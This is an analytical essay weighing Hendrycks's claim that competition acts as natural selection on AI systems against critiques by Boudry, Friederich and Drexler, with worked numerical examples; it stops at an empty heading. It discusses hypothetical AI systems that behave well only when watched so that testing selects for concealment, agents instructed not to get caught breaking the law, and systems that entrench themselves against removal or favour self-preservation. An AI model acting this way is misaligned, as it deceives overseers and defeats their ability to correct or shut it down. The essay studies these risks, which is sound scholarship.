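# Does the evolutionary analogy add explanatory power to AI race arguments?

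## What the dispute is about and what would count as explaining more

An AI race is competition between companies or states in which each one benefits from moving faster, even if all of them would be safer moving slower. Most warnings about such races rest on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and several later writers have made a second argument. They hold that competition also works as natural selection on the AI systems themselves, so that the most widely used systems come to have traits that no developer intended. Some critics think this is false, while others think it may well be true but adds nothing to the older argument.

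### The race argument

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model ready and can either spend six months testing it for safety or release it now. If both test, each has a decent share of the market and a low risk of disaster, an outcome worth 3 to each. If only one tests, the one that releases takes most of the customers (worth 4) and the other gets few (worth 1). If both release, they split the market and face a higher risk of disaster (worth 2 to each). Alder does better by releasing whatever Birch does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Birch tests and 2 instead of 1 if Birch releases. The same is true for Birch. So both release and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had tested.

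Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make this case at length for companies and militaries. One of their examples is Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine in February 2023. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. They call such situations "classic game-theoretic dilemmas".

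The argument so far doesn't depend on evolution, because Alder and Birch can see the payoffs and respond to them. The prediction is about how they will act, and the only thing it implies about their systems is that they will be less tested. Hendrycks and colleagues then "re-frame" the same pressures as an evolutionary trend among AI systems. Most of the dispute is over whether this re-framing adds new predictions or only changes the vocabulary.

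### Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection, in the minimal sense that all sides accept, requires neither genes nor living things. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements: individuals in a population differ, the differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes them in full. A 1985 version of the requirements dropped the reference to phenotypes (an organism's observable characteristics), leaving three abstract principles that Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, calls variation, retention and differential fitness. "Fitness" here means only the rate at which people or machines copy a variant, imitate it or keep it in use, regardless of the variant's value to anyone.

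AI systems seem to meet all three conditions easily. They vary because many developers make many systems and customers adapt them further. They retain traits because companies build new models on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes, and even a model trained from scratch usually inherits an architecture, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks adds that retention doesn't require biological reproduction, only that each version resemble the one before. AI systems also differ in fitness, since some clearly spread further than others.

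Suppose the two developers, Alder and Birch, each start with 500 business customers, and Alder's assistant asks for confirmation before any risky step while Birch's doesn't. Every year 80 per cent of Alder's customers renew and 90 per cent of Birch's do. New firms replace those that leave, and each copies the choice of a remaining customer picked at random. After one year Birch has 450 of the 850 remaining customers, or 53 per cent, and the newcomers preserve that proportion. After ten years Birch has about 76 per cent, so most assistants in use skip the confirmation step, although neither company has changed its product. That change in the population is natural selection in the minimal sense.

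In an appendix, Hendrycks also gives a stricter statement of the conditions, taken from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires a trait to covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and the trait itself must cause part of that covariance. If Birch's assistant spreads because Birch has the better sales team, the missing confirmation step spreads too, but there has been no selection for it. The stricter version also rules out "developmental bias" in what passes from one generation to the next. Engineers who deliberately change each new version in a chosen direction look very much like a source of such bias.

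Change needs variation, but the variation must also be bounded, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), which derives Lewontin's recipe from a more general process. Selection has nothing to accumulate in a population whose members bear little resemblance to their predecessors.

The minimal conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that meet them, including musical genres, legal systems and car designs, and says that not all of them pose a risk to people. Dog breeding also meets the conditions. Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions don't restrict where variation comes from, or who or what decides which variants multiply. The remaining question for Hendrycks is how intense the selection will be, while his critics also ask what kind of selection it will be.

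A more literal test is whether a language model can copy itself with variations that its copies inherit. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that very small models can. Selection improved how well they replicated, and over longer lineages they adapted to narrow niches. The paper also found that large, capable models are not heading toward this kind of self-replication. The only real large language model tested, one of the smallest available, could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget. So for the systems people buy, the copying that matters is still mostly done by people and companies.

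### Units of selection

Any claim about selection needs a population of things that get copied and compared. Biologists call these things units of selection and often divide them into two kinds. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) distinguishes replicators, which pass on copies, from interactors, which act in the world and so determine which replicators do well. In biology, the standard pair is the gene and the organism. In AI, the replicator might be a trained model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it up), and the interactor might be the running assistant that pleases or annoys a customer.

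There are at least six candidates for the unit in AI, and they behave differently.

| Unit | How copying happens | What helps one spread |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter settings during training | The training algorithm replaces old values with new ones | Lower error or higher reward |
| Trained models | Companies duplicate the weights, adjust them, or train successors on their outputs | Performance, price, popularity |
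| System prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) | Developers paste and adapt text | Good results for whoever uses the text |
| Agents (a model with its tools, memory and instructions) | Customers start more of them, or the agent copies itself | Usefulness, or the trouble of removing it |
| Training methods | Researchers publish, change jobs and imitate | Better models for the same money |
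| Companies | Rivals imitate them and investors fund similar ones | Revenue and survival |

Parameter settings are the most doubtful entry. An ordinary training run repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers, with no population of rival sets leaving more or fewer descendants. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, therefore treats training as development, comparable to the growth of one organism, and takes whole trained models and their lineages as the units. Even there, the result depends on successors inheriting substantial structure from their parents, lineages differing in inherited ways, and success in deployment raising the chance that someone copies, keeps or builds on a model. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by contrast, notes a formal connection between reinforcement learning (training by reward)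 and evolutionary dynamics. The two positions are compatible, because reward can make some outputs of a model more frequent, much as selection makes some variants more frequent, without any competition between models.

Arguments about AI evolution often switch from one unit of selection to another without notice. Hendrycks begins with agents that differ in their goals and constraints. To show that competition has already been eroding safety, he then compares Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose rules people could inspect, with later systems that learned for themselves and that nobody fully understands. But in that case one method, deep learning, replaced another, hand-written symbolic programming. No lineage of chess agents grew more opaque with each generation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* moves on to companies. Part of its evidence that people have only nominal influence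 over which AI systems spread is OpenAI's 2019 change from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" structure, made to raise capital. There, an organisation changed its own policy in response to an incentive, which is the same predicament as Alder and Birch's. Both histories can be accurate without showing that ruthless agents outcompete considerate ones.

The slide matters because a trait can be an advantage at one level and not at another. Hendrycks calls the traits he fears "selfish", meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. His appendix gives the example of a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is an altruist as an individual, yet its death helps to spread the information it shares with its relatives. AI companies and their products can differ in a similar way. A company struggling to survive may do best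 by selling the most obedient assistant on the market, the one that is easiest to switch off, if that is what buyers want. An argument from pressure on companies to selfishness in their products therefore needs a further premise about what buyers and deployers reward.

### The other evolutionary analogy

Readers may confuse this analogy with a better-known one, which compares the training of a single AI system with the evolution that shaped human beings. According to that argument, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people want ice cream and friendship and often use contraception, so a system trained towards some goal may likewise end up wanting something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

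The usual objection to the analogy is that training and evolution work differently. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in a lifetime, while gradient descent (the standard training procedure) adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They see training as closer to a child's upbringing than to the evolution of a species. The forum post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution produces a type of organism while a training run produces an individual mind, so evolution's failure to instil one abstract goal in every human is weak evidence about what training can do.

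The claim at issue here is that AI systems themselves undergo selection. It does not depend on any likeness between training and evolution, so these objections could all succeed without affecting it. If training worked perfectly and every system wanted exactly what its developer specified, the worry of Yudkowsky and Soares would disappear, but Hendrycks's would remain because developers and customers could still specify different things. In one of his examples, some companies instruct their agents never to break the law and others instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group has more options, so its agents may earn more and spread faster while following their instructions exactly.

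### Three tests

An evolutionary description can be correct and still explain nothing. Boudry and Friederich give the example of the cocker spaniel. One could say that its genes cleverly manipulate breeders into making more copies of them by producing floppy ears. That isn't strictly wrong, but once we know that breeders liked the ears, describing the genes as manipulative adds nothing to the explanation. An evolutionary account of AI has to do better, and three questions can show whether it does.

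One test is whether the evolutionary account predicts something that the actors' payoffs and intentions do not. If Birch dropped the confirmation step because its managers knew that customers disliked it, their motives fully explain the change. If neither company had noticed that the step mattered, no one could have predicted the market's drift from the managers' intentions, though a game theorist could reply that it could have been predicted from the customers' payoffs. The account would pass most clearly if it predicted the spread of a trait that neither sellers nor buyers were choosing. Such a trait could spread because it came with something they did choose, or because it made a system hard to remove.

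Selection helps explain why a trait became common only if removing selection would have changed the outcome. The test is to keep the engineers, budgets and incentives the same but give every variant the same number of copies. If the trait becomes common anyway, because engineers put it into each new version, selection doesn't explain its spread. Something close to this comparison is possible in the laboratory. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, content under selection adapted, while content that made no difference to replication changed only by chance. Nobody can switch off selection in the market for AI, so the evidence there has to be less direct.

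Another test is whether the evolutionary account changes the remedy. The race argument supports altering the payoffs, for example through liability or an agreement that makes waiting viable. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their chief recommendation is instead that the "reproduction" of AI systems remain under complete and centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible way of telling when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to warrant such controls. The game between Alder and Birch gives a regulator no reason to measure evolvability. If both accounts led to the same remedies in practice, this test would count against the evolutionary one.

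The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) acknowledge in *Reply to Boudry* that Boudry also sees uncontrolled AI evolution as a grave threat, but thinks they overstate how near it is. Three objections remain. The objection from deliberate design and regulation is that people decide which systems to build, sell and withdraw, so AI is closer to domestication than to the blind selection that shaped wild animals. The timescale objection is that selection needs many rounds of copying to build up a trait, and engineers redesign systems, or governments step in, before those rounds have run. The redundancy objection is that whatever is true in the evolutionary account was already in the game theory.

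## The case that competition selects AI traits whatever developers intend

Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if most developers don't want them to be. Hendrycks's confidence varies between sources. In the paper's outline of the argument, evolutionary forces "could" have this effect. In slides for a machine-learning safety course, Hendrycks (2024) calls some misalignment (a mismatch between what systems do and what people want) inevitable given natural selection.

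The two premises also reinforce each other. Selfish systems would be more likely to take control away from people, who would then be less able to interfere with selection. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could stop the process by ending the competition that drives it.

### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks supports the first premise mainly with biology. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of grazing animals, first infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for every cub would soon lose ground to the genes of lions that kill rivals' cubs. Neither animal intends harm, and Hendrycks doesn't think an AI has to intend harm to be selfish. On this definition, an AI that puts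 someone out of work by automating their job has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human being. The same is true of a chatbot so charming that its users would protest if anyone switched it off, and of a system that helps engineers build more capable but less understandable successors.

This definition is so wide that a power loom would meet it, since looms spread at the expense of hand weavers. That makes the first premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because "the most influential AIs will be selfish" could be true in a world where AI had merely displaced a lot of office workers.

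The worrying version of the argument needs more specific traits, and Hendrycks names deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The 2024 slides describe all three as useful for spreading information. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Hendrycks is more careful about the last two, noting that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that hoards power may do worse than one that spends its resources on making helpers, and elephants evolved to be smaller where there were no predators. So even if selection favours whatever spreads, showing that power-seeking or self-preserving systems will spread takes a further argument about circumstances.

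In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks illustrates how selfishness can beat generosity with a population of foxes that share all their food. In a hard season, one fox steals from the common store, and her cubs survive while others starve. If the cubs inherit the habit, thieves become more common with each generation. Everyone did well under sharing, but it was what biologists call evolutionarily unstable, because it could not survive once a thief appeared. The textbook adds that when food is plentiful, a thief gains little and the group may punish her, so altruists can persist. The first premise, that selfishness beats generosity, therefore depends on how harsh the competition is.

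At least one recent paper, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), accepts that evolutionary AI is dangerous but rejects selfishness as the reason. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside Hendrycks among the warnings that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. Anyone who accepts Hendrycks's second premise but doubts the first can take the position in Ramsey and Tao's title. If selection in the market is strong and rewards low cost or the power to hold attention, it could fill the market with harmful systems whether or not "selfish" is a good word for them.

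### Why people could not count on altruism

Many organisms help each other. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night, and worker ants give up reproduction. Hendrycks therefore has to explain why selection wouldn't make AI systems helpful too, and he goes through the known mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation one at a time.

Kin selection is the tendency of genes for helping relatives to spread, because relatives often carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the condition for it:

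$$r \times b > c$$

Here $r$ is the relatedness between helper and recipient, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $c$ is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for self-sacrifice can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks's one-sentence version reverses the inequality, but the argument that follows uses it correctly.) Relatedness is close to one between two copies of the same model but close to zero between an AI system and a person, so no realistic benefit to the person would be large enough for selection to favour helping them. Kin selection would then make AIs favour one another over people. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not like AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

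Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour, and indirect reciprocity means helping in order to gain a good reputation. Both work only while the other party has something to offer. People cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks expects that AIs far more capable than any human would likewise see little to gain from cooperating with us.

Group selection could favour cooperation if groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. But a group of humans and AIs would have to outperform AIs that broke away from it, and Hendrycks doubts that it would once the humans only slowed it down. Selection between groups also tends to make their members hostile to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which are often generous within their own troop but vicious towards others.

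Hendrycks also considers whether very intelligent systems would work out that they ought to treat people well. This would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the systems act on them. Any of these might hold, but Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to rely on all three.

This is the most carefully argued part of the paper, but most of it concerns a later stage of AI. The case against reciprocity applies only once people have nothing left to trade, and at present they supply the chips and electricity and pay for subscriptions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people would initially select cooperative AIs, but expect this to change once AIs run most processes and deal mainly with each other. If they are right, the failure of altruism can't explain why selfish systems would gain ground before then, so the explanation has to come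 from the second premise.

### Whether selection will occur, and in which direction

To show that natural selection may dominate AI development, Hendrycks has to establish that it will happen and that it will be strong enough to override what people want. He argues for the first point directly, from the Lewontin conditions.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will vary, and rejects the picture of a single all-powerful system escaping from a laboratory. There are already many AI systems, and customers will go on wanting different things from them. An army needs different agents than an advertising firm does. He adds that varied populations adapt faster and resist shocks better, as a mixture of crops does, so varied AI populations will tend to spread. This second argument is weaker because, unlike the first, it appeals to what is good for the population as a whole, and Hendrycks warns elsewhere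 in the paper against assuming that evolution works for the good of the species.

Retention is an easy condition to meet because it doesn't require reproduction. In Hendrycks's example, chemistry descends from alchemy because teachers passed on the ideas that kept explaining things and dropped the rest. The textbook adds a route specific to AI, in which existing systems help create the training data for new ones and evaluate what they learn, so the new systems tend to resemble the existing ones.

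Hendrycks argues for differential fitness by listing several traits that could make one AI system spread further than another. Being useful is the obvious one. Seeming useful also helps, and training can produce a system that seems more useful than it is. If human raters reward the answers they believe to be correct, they will reward false answers wherever they are mistaken, and the system will learn to tell people what they expect to hear. Hendrycks also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in a company's daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. Over the years managers will switch off more of the first kind, so the second kind will make up more of what remains, even if no manager prefers entangled systems.

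That last example comes close to what an evolutionary account needs, because the trait spreads when people fail to remove the systems that have it, even if nobody prefers the trait. But it is a thought experiment, and Hendrycks gives no count of systems that survived this way.

Even when the three conditions are met, they show only that some traits will become more common, not which ones. Whether those traits harm people depends on what the people who buy, copy and retire AI systems can see and what they reward. In Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve, the fairer and more efficient legal systems tend to survive, and regulation can affect which car designs do well. Yet when contrasting this account with earlier theories of AI risk, Hendrycks writes as if the conditions alone showed that selection would distort the AI population against human interests.

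### The agent with weaker constraints

Hendrycks's main example of selection in a harmful direction compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom use its extra freedom, but it will outperform the first when breaking the law helps, and companies will copy the agent that gets better results.

Suppose each agent handles 1,000 import contracts a year at a profit of £100 each, or £100,000 in total. On each of 20 contracts, a false customs declaration would bring in an extra £2,000 but carry a 10 per cent chance of a £10,000 fine. The expected fine is £1,000, so each false declaration adds £1,000 on average. The strict agent makes none and earns £100,000. The loose agent makes all 20 and earns about £120,000, while obeying the law on 98 per cent of its contracts.

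If the number of companies using each agent grows in proportion to its profits, the ratio of loose agents to strict ones rises by a fifth every year. Starting from equal numbers, loose agents make up 71 per cent of the total after five years. If the fine were raised to £30,000, each false declaration would lose money on average. A loose agent that calculates correctly would then behave like the strict one and earn the same. Under these assumptions, the loose agent therefore never earns less than the strict one and sometimes earns more.

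This result doesn't require anyone to intend harm, because the companies want profits and see only profits. Hendrycks stresses that as AI systems become harder to understand, people will judge them by whether they achieve their goals and will copy the successful ones, provided that nobody detects the bad behaviour. As another example of a group producing an outcome its members didn't seek, Hendrycks cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model, which showed how neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even if every resident wants some diversity. The model supports the general point but isn't an example of selection, because the residents move house for their own reasons and don't copy each other.

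However, somebody did write the loose instruction. The example explains how a trait that a few companies chose could become the norm in a market where most people would have rejected it, but not how a trait that nobody chose could appear. Hendrycks explains that with a different mechanism, based on testing. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, so a test meant to reward clean cars rewarded cars that were clean only when tested. Now suppose that a few AIs in a large population happen to behave well when people are watching and badly otherwise. If people switch off the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, those few survive, and the effort to remove bad behaviour makes concealment more common. Selection would then explain a trait that no developer's intention could, though Hendrycks supports the mechanism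 with examples from cars, politicians and the evolution of human predators, not from a population of AI systems.

The customs example also has a weak point that the paper doesn't discuss. An extra option can't hurt an agent that decides alone, but it can when other people know about it, because some customers may refuse to hand their accounts to an agent that will cheat when cheating pays. The strict agent in the example would close the gap if its reputation brought in 200 more contracts a year. Hendrycks's mechanism is therefore weaker where customers, insurers and regulators can check which instruction an agent is following.

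### Why one careful developer is not enough

Hendrycks illustrates the stakes with two stories that he calls hypothetical. In the optimistic one, a laboratory named OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence. It sells the algorithm at a price low enough to discourage competitors and comes to dominate the market as Google dominates search. Its researchers remain trustworthy, so most of the world's AI reflects their good intentions. This works because OpenMind has removed the competition, and careless variants cannot spread when every important system comes from one source.

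Hendrycks finds that highly improbable because, with several developers, a careful one can make its own systems safe, but others will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete them. In the customs example, even if nine companies in ten begin with the strict agent, the loose one catches up in about twelve years, because the careful majority has changed the starting numbers but not the growth rates. To stop the process, somebody has to make the loose agent less profitable or keep it off the market.

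In the second story, companies start by letting AI draft emails. Human supervisors check the output carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. A company that used to give its advertising agent detailed descriptions now tells it to produce a new campaign based on past successes. Agents acquire bank accounts, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire, and companies that resist these changes fall behind. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and human intentions have little effect.

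The claim that selection will *dominate* rests mostly on this second story. Elsewhere Hendrycks argues conditionally that the pressure will be intense if AIs adapt quickly (critics dispute this claim about the speed of AI generations), if there are many varied AIs, or if competition is fierce. That argument is reasonable but leaves open how far these conditions hold. The story supplies the missing steps, in which oversight disappears and nobody restores it. Pilgrim and colleagues, who take the risk seriously enough to test a version of it experimentally, describe the arguments in this literature as "largely made in the abstract".

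### Natural and artificial selection

One objection is that people choose which AI systems to build, so the selection is artificial, as in dog breeding. Hendrycks answers in the appendix that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful here, because people who are nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If an engineer picks the more profitable version of an agent because the company would otherwise lose its customers, competition has determined the engineer's choice. On that view, Hendrycks writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". The appendix also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

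Hendrycks argues that even deliberate selection against selfish traits may fail, since capable agents can hide them during tests and rival developers can keep producing them. It may also come too late. Once people depend on a system, replacing it can be as hard as shutting down the internet to build a more secure one. Anyone who thinks natural selection is negligible must therefore show that adaptation will be slow and that there will be few different agents and little competition.

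The second answer is better than the first. Competitive pressure narrows an engineer's choices, but the engineer can still look ahead, compare designs that nobody has built and change several traits at once. Critics object that Hendrycks moves between two senses of selection here. The second answer avoids this objection because it treats people as the ones selecting and explains why they may not get what they select for.

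### The argument's place beside the AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues put the evolutionary argument in their chapter on the AI race, after sections on military and corporate competition. In those sections, they explain why armies and companies would hand more decisions to AI despite the dangers. In the evolutionary section, they extend this trend over a longer period and describe the population of AI systems that would result.

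The paper's most concrete example comes from social media. A platform tries various content formats and recommendation algorithms, keeps and refines those that hold users' attention, and drops the rest. Rivals copy the winners, and the paper calls the result "survival of the most addictive". The industry is real and the process recognisable, but the platforms wanted more screen time, so their motives already explain much of the outcome.

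The evolutionary section also changes who stands to lose the race. In the game between Alder and Birch, the worst result is that both companies bear a higher risk of disaster, and the systems they sell are not competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the winner of an AI race would be "AIs themselves" rather than a country or a company. They expect AI systems increasingly to affect which other AI systems people keep and copy, and later to direct the development of new ones. Selection could then continue after human competition had stopped driving it. This claim has no counterpart in the race argument and is also the one furthest from present evidence. It is illustrated by a short story, "Autonomous Economy", in which people make more of the best-performing models and unwittingly spread deception and self-preservation as well.

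The textbook restates the case more formally, adding the Price equation, an identity for tracking how a population's average trait changes, and an "information's eye view" modelled on Richard Dawkins's idea that evolution preserves genes more than organisms. From this Hendrycks infers a further risk, that the parts of a system may spread at the expense of the whole. Mitochondrial genes pass only through mothers, so a variant that produces more daughters can spread even when it harms the organism's other genes. By analogy, if an AI agent splits a task among sub-agents, some of them could work for their own continuation, which would harm the user's goal even if the user had specified it correctly. The supporting cases are gut bacteria, political coups and boardroom fights at OpenAI, so this argument also rests on analogy.

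One passage in the textbook weakens the claim that company behaviour is evidence of selection. After OpenAI changed its structure in 2019, some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later turned to commercial products as well. Hendrycks describes this as evolutionary pressure on researchers, but adds that it happens without "actual selection events", because the researchers foresee what would happen if they fell behind and change course beforehand. Hendrycks still counts the result as selection against ideas about safety, but the researchers are acting on foresight, as Alder and Birch do.

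## The case that AI systems are bred rather than wild

Foresight is also central to the fullest philosophical criticism of Hendrycks's argument, Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, but they don't think we can infer much from this about what AI systems will be like. To predict which traits selection will produce, we also need to know whether selection is blind or people decide which variants to copy.

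Friederich worries much more about the dangers of AI than Boudry does, and the two spent years trying to persuade each other before writing the paper together. The paper leaves aside the well-known argument from instrumental convergence. According to this argument, staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them even if selection had played no part in making it. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still fear advanced AI for that reason.

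### Darwinian spaces

The Lewontin conditions only separate processes that count as natural selection from those that don't. For finer distinctions, Boudry and Friederich use the "Darwinian spaces" that Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009. Each axis of these abstract spaces represents a feature that makes a population a clearer or more doubtful case of Darwinian evolution. One axis is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high but not perfect. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck. Populations also differ in whether only specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm, can start the next generation, and in how smooth their "fitness landscape" is. On a smooth landscape, small changes in design make small differences to success, so a population can improve gradually, whereas on a rugged one most small changes bring no improvement.

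Most animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, but many other cases are doubtful. Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells. Empires grow at different rates without having offspring. Most computer viruses multiply at different rates but never mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on.

AI development differs greatly from the clear cases of evolution in several ways. Cells copy DNA with at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters, and those rare errors supply the variation that evolution acts on. Developers don't rely on copying errors to improve AI models. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't specify whether the variation will come from accidents or from designers, or whether the typical change will be small or large.

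AI developers also borrow from each other. An animal inherits its genes from one or two parents, so its ancestry forms a branching tree. A new AI model can combine ideas from several rival companies, and borrowing is easier when companies publish their models. Biologists call this kind of borrowing horizontal transmission. Boudry and Friederich argue that as lineages become tangled, natural selection "loses traction".

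This is one of their weaker points, because bacteria often acquire genes from other lineages, as the paper notes, and still adapt very well. But borrowing does change what spreads. If Alder copies Birch's decision to drop the confirmation step, the decision has spread but Birch's line of models hasn't, so it would be a mistake to expect Birch's models to develop traits that protect their lineage against Alder's.

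The most important axis in Boudry and Friederich's argument is how much intelligent agents direct the evolutionary process. Aircraft designers understand aerodynamics well enough to predict what a new wing will do, so they can skip thousands of bad wings and make large jumps between designs. AI engineers understand their systems less well, but they can also predict some effects of a change before they make it. People can use foresight both when they decide which variants to create and when they decide which to copy. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to copy matters more. For example, a dog breeder who has no influence over mutations can still choose which dogs reproduce.

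The framework doesn't quantify any of these axes or specify how much direction it takes before selection stops favouring selfishness. It gives good reasons to doubt that AI systems will turn out like wild animals, but it can't be used to predict what they will be like instead.

### Control of reproduction

Biologists usually distinguish domesticated animals from others by whether humans control their reproduction. This was already the defining criterion in Darwin's time, according to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (2026), a study of Darwin's terms, and many modern definitions retain it. Domestication is a matter of degree, and house cats are at best partly domesticated because the great majority choose their own mates.

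Boudry and Friederich judge that AI systems are still firmly domesticated by this standard. OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4 and when to release it. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate random variants of a program and keep the best, but people decide when to start and stop them and what to do with the results. Developers will also try to remove systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, which puts those systems at a disadvantage. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom they quote, expects that a system that didn't do what we want would be "severely unfit and soon die out".

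Their main objection to Hendrycks is that his argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The claim that AI systems will undergo natural selection is true in the minimal sense, which covers dog breeding and car design. The claim that natural selection tends to produce selfishness is based on animals such as lions and liver flukes, whose reproduction nobody controls. To conclude that AI systems will become selfish, Hendrycks needs both claims to be true in the same sense. They add that whether breeding counts as natural selection is only a question of words, as long as a writer uses the term consistently.

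Their counterexample is dog breeding, which meets all three Lewontin conditions. Breeders have still made many dogs unaggressive and obedient, because people often kill a dog that attacks them or prevent it from breeding. Breeders of fighting dogs selected for aggression and got vicious animals, so the result depended on what the breeders wanted.

The objection succeeds against the part of Hendrycks's case that reasons from wild animals. It is weaker against the example of the agent that avoids getting caught breaking the law, because that example doesn't rely on biology. Companies knowingly choose that agent because it earns more. People control its reproduction throughout, so it counts as domesticated by this definition, yet the habit of breaking the law still spreads.

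Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". An army that selects the most lethal of its AI weapons has domesticated them, and some people breed dogs, such as the American Bully XL, that can kill their owners. They conclude only that competition doesn't favour selfish systems by default. It favours whatever buyers, regulators and courts reward, which in aviation and nuclear power turned out to be safety. Hendrycks replies that competition leaves people little choice about what to select, but this doesn't show that they will select selfish systems, because competition may force them to build an obedient assistant.

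### What developers select

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a similar argument, which according to Boudry he developed independently. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", people expect an intelligent system to behave like an animal, with its own goals and a wish to survive. In the "resource frame", people treat intelligence as something they can shape and combine for many purposes.

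On this account, the creature frame is wrong because it ignores what each process selects. In nature, whole organisms live or die. Every animal alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so its abilities all developed to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, developers select parameters that reduce errors, architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably work and datasets that produce the behaviour they want. They don't select for the system's own survival at any of these levels. Drexler concludes that a drive to survive doesn't arise by default.

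Failure also has a different effect in training than in evolution. An organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on to later generations, but a model that performs badly partway through training still contributes to the final one, because the training algorithm uses its errors to calculate the next adjustment. There may also be no lasting individual to preserve, since one AI product can consist of dozens of models that start when a task requires them and stop when it ends.

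Drexler makes a strong case that intelligent systems need not have a survival instinct. His argument is less convincing as a claim that selection never acts on whole systems, since he also writes that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes. Companies keep some models in service for years and withdraw others after months. A model that has become hard to remove from a customer's operations will last longer even if nothing in its training rewarded survival, which was Hendrycks's point about entangled systems.

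Drexler's argument about the burden of proof has a similar gap. He says that people who think all sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous must defend a universal claim, while their critics need only show that some safe designs exist. That is fair against anyone who makes the universal claim. But Hendrycks allows that a careful developer could build safe systems, and argues that less careful ones would outcompete it. Showing that a safe design exists doesn't answer this argument, because customers may not buy that design.

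Drexler thinks domesticated AI can still be dangerous, and expects the harm to come from systems that people have selected too successfully for pleasing them. The example is again social media, whose recommendation systems had no goals of their own but caused addiction and polarisation by doing what their owners selected them to do. More capable AI selected in the same way could weaken people's judgement and their ability to run their own affairs while keeping them satisfied.

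Another risk comes from the training data. Language models learn from text by people who want to live, gain power and defeat their rivals, and a model can imitate them when the context suggests it. Drexler calls this mimicry and thinks it is easier to correct than an instinct, because it depends on context and developers can train against it. Mimicry matters for the evolutionary argument because it can bring self-protective behaviour into an AI population without any selection for it, and selection could then act on that behaviour like any other variation.

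### Breeders and ecosystems

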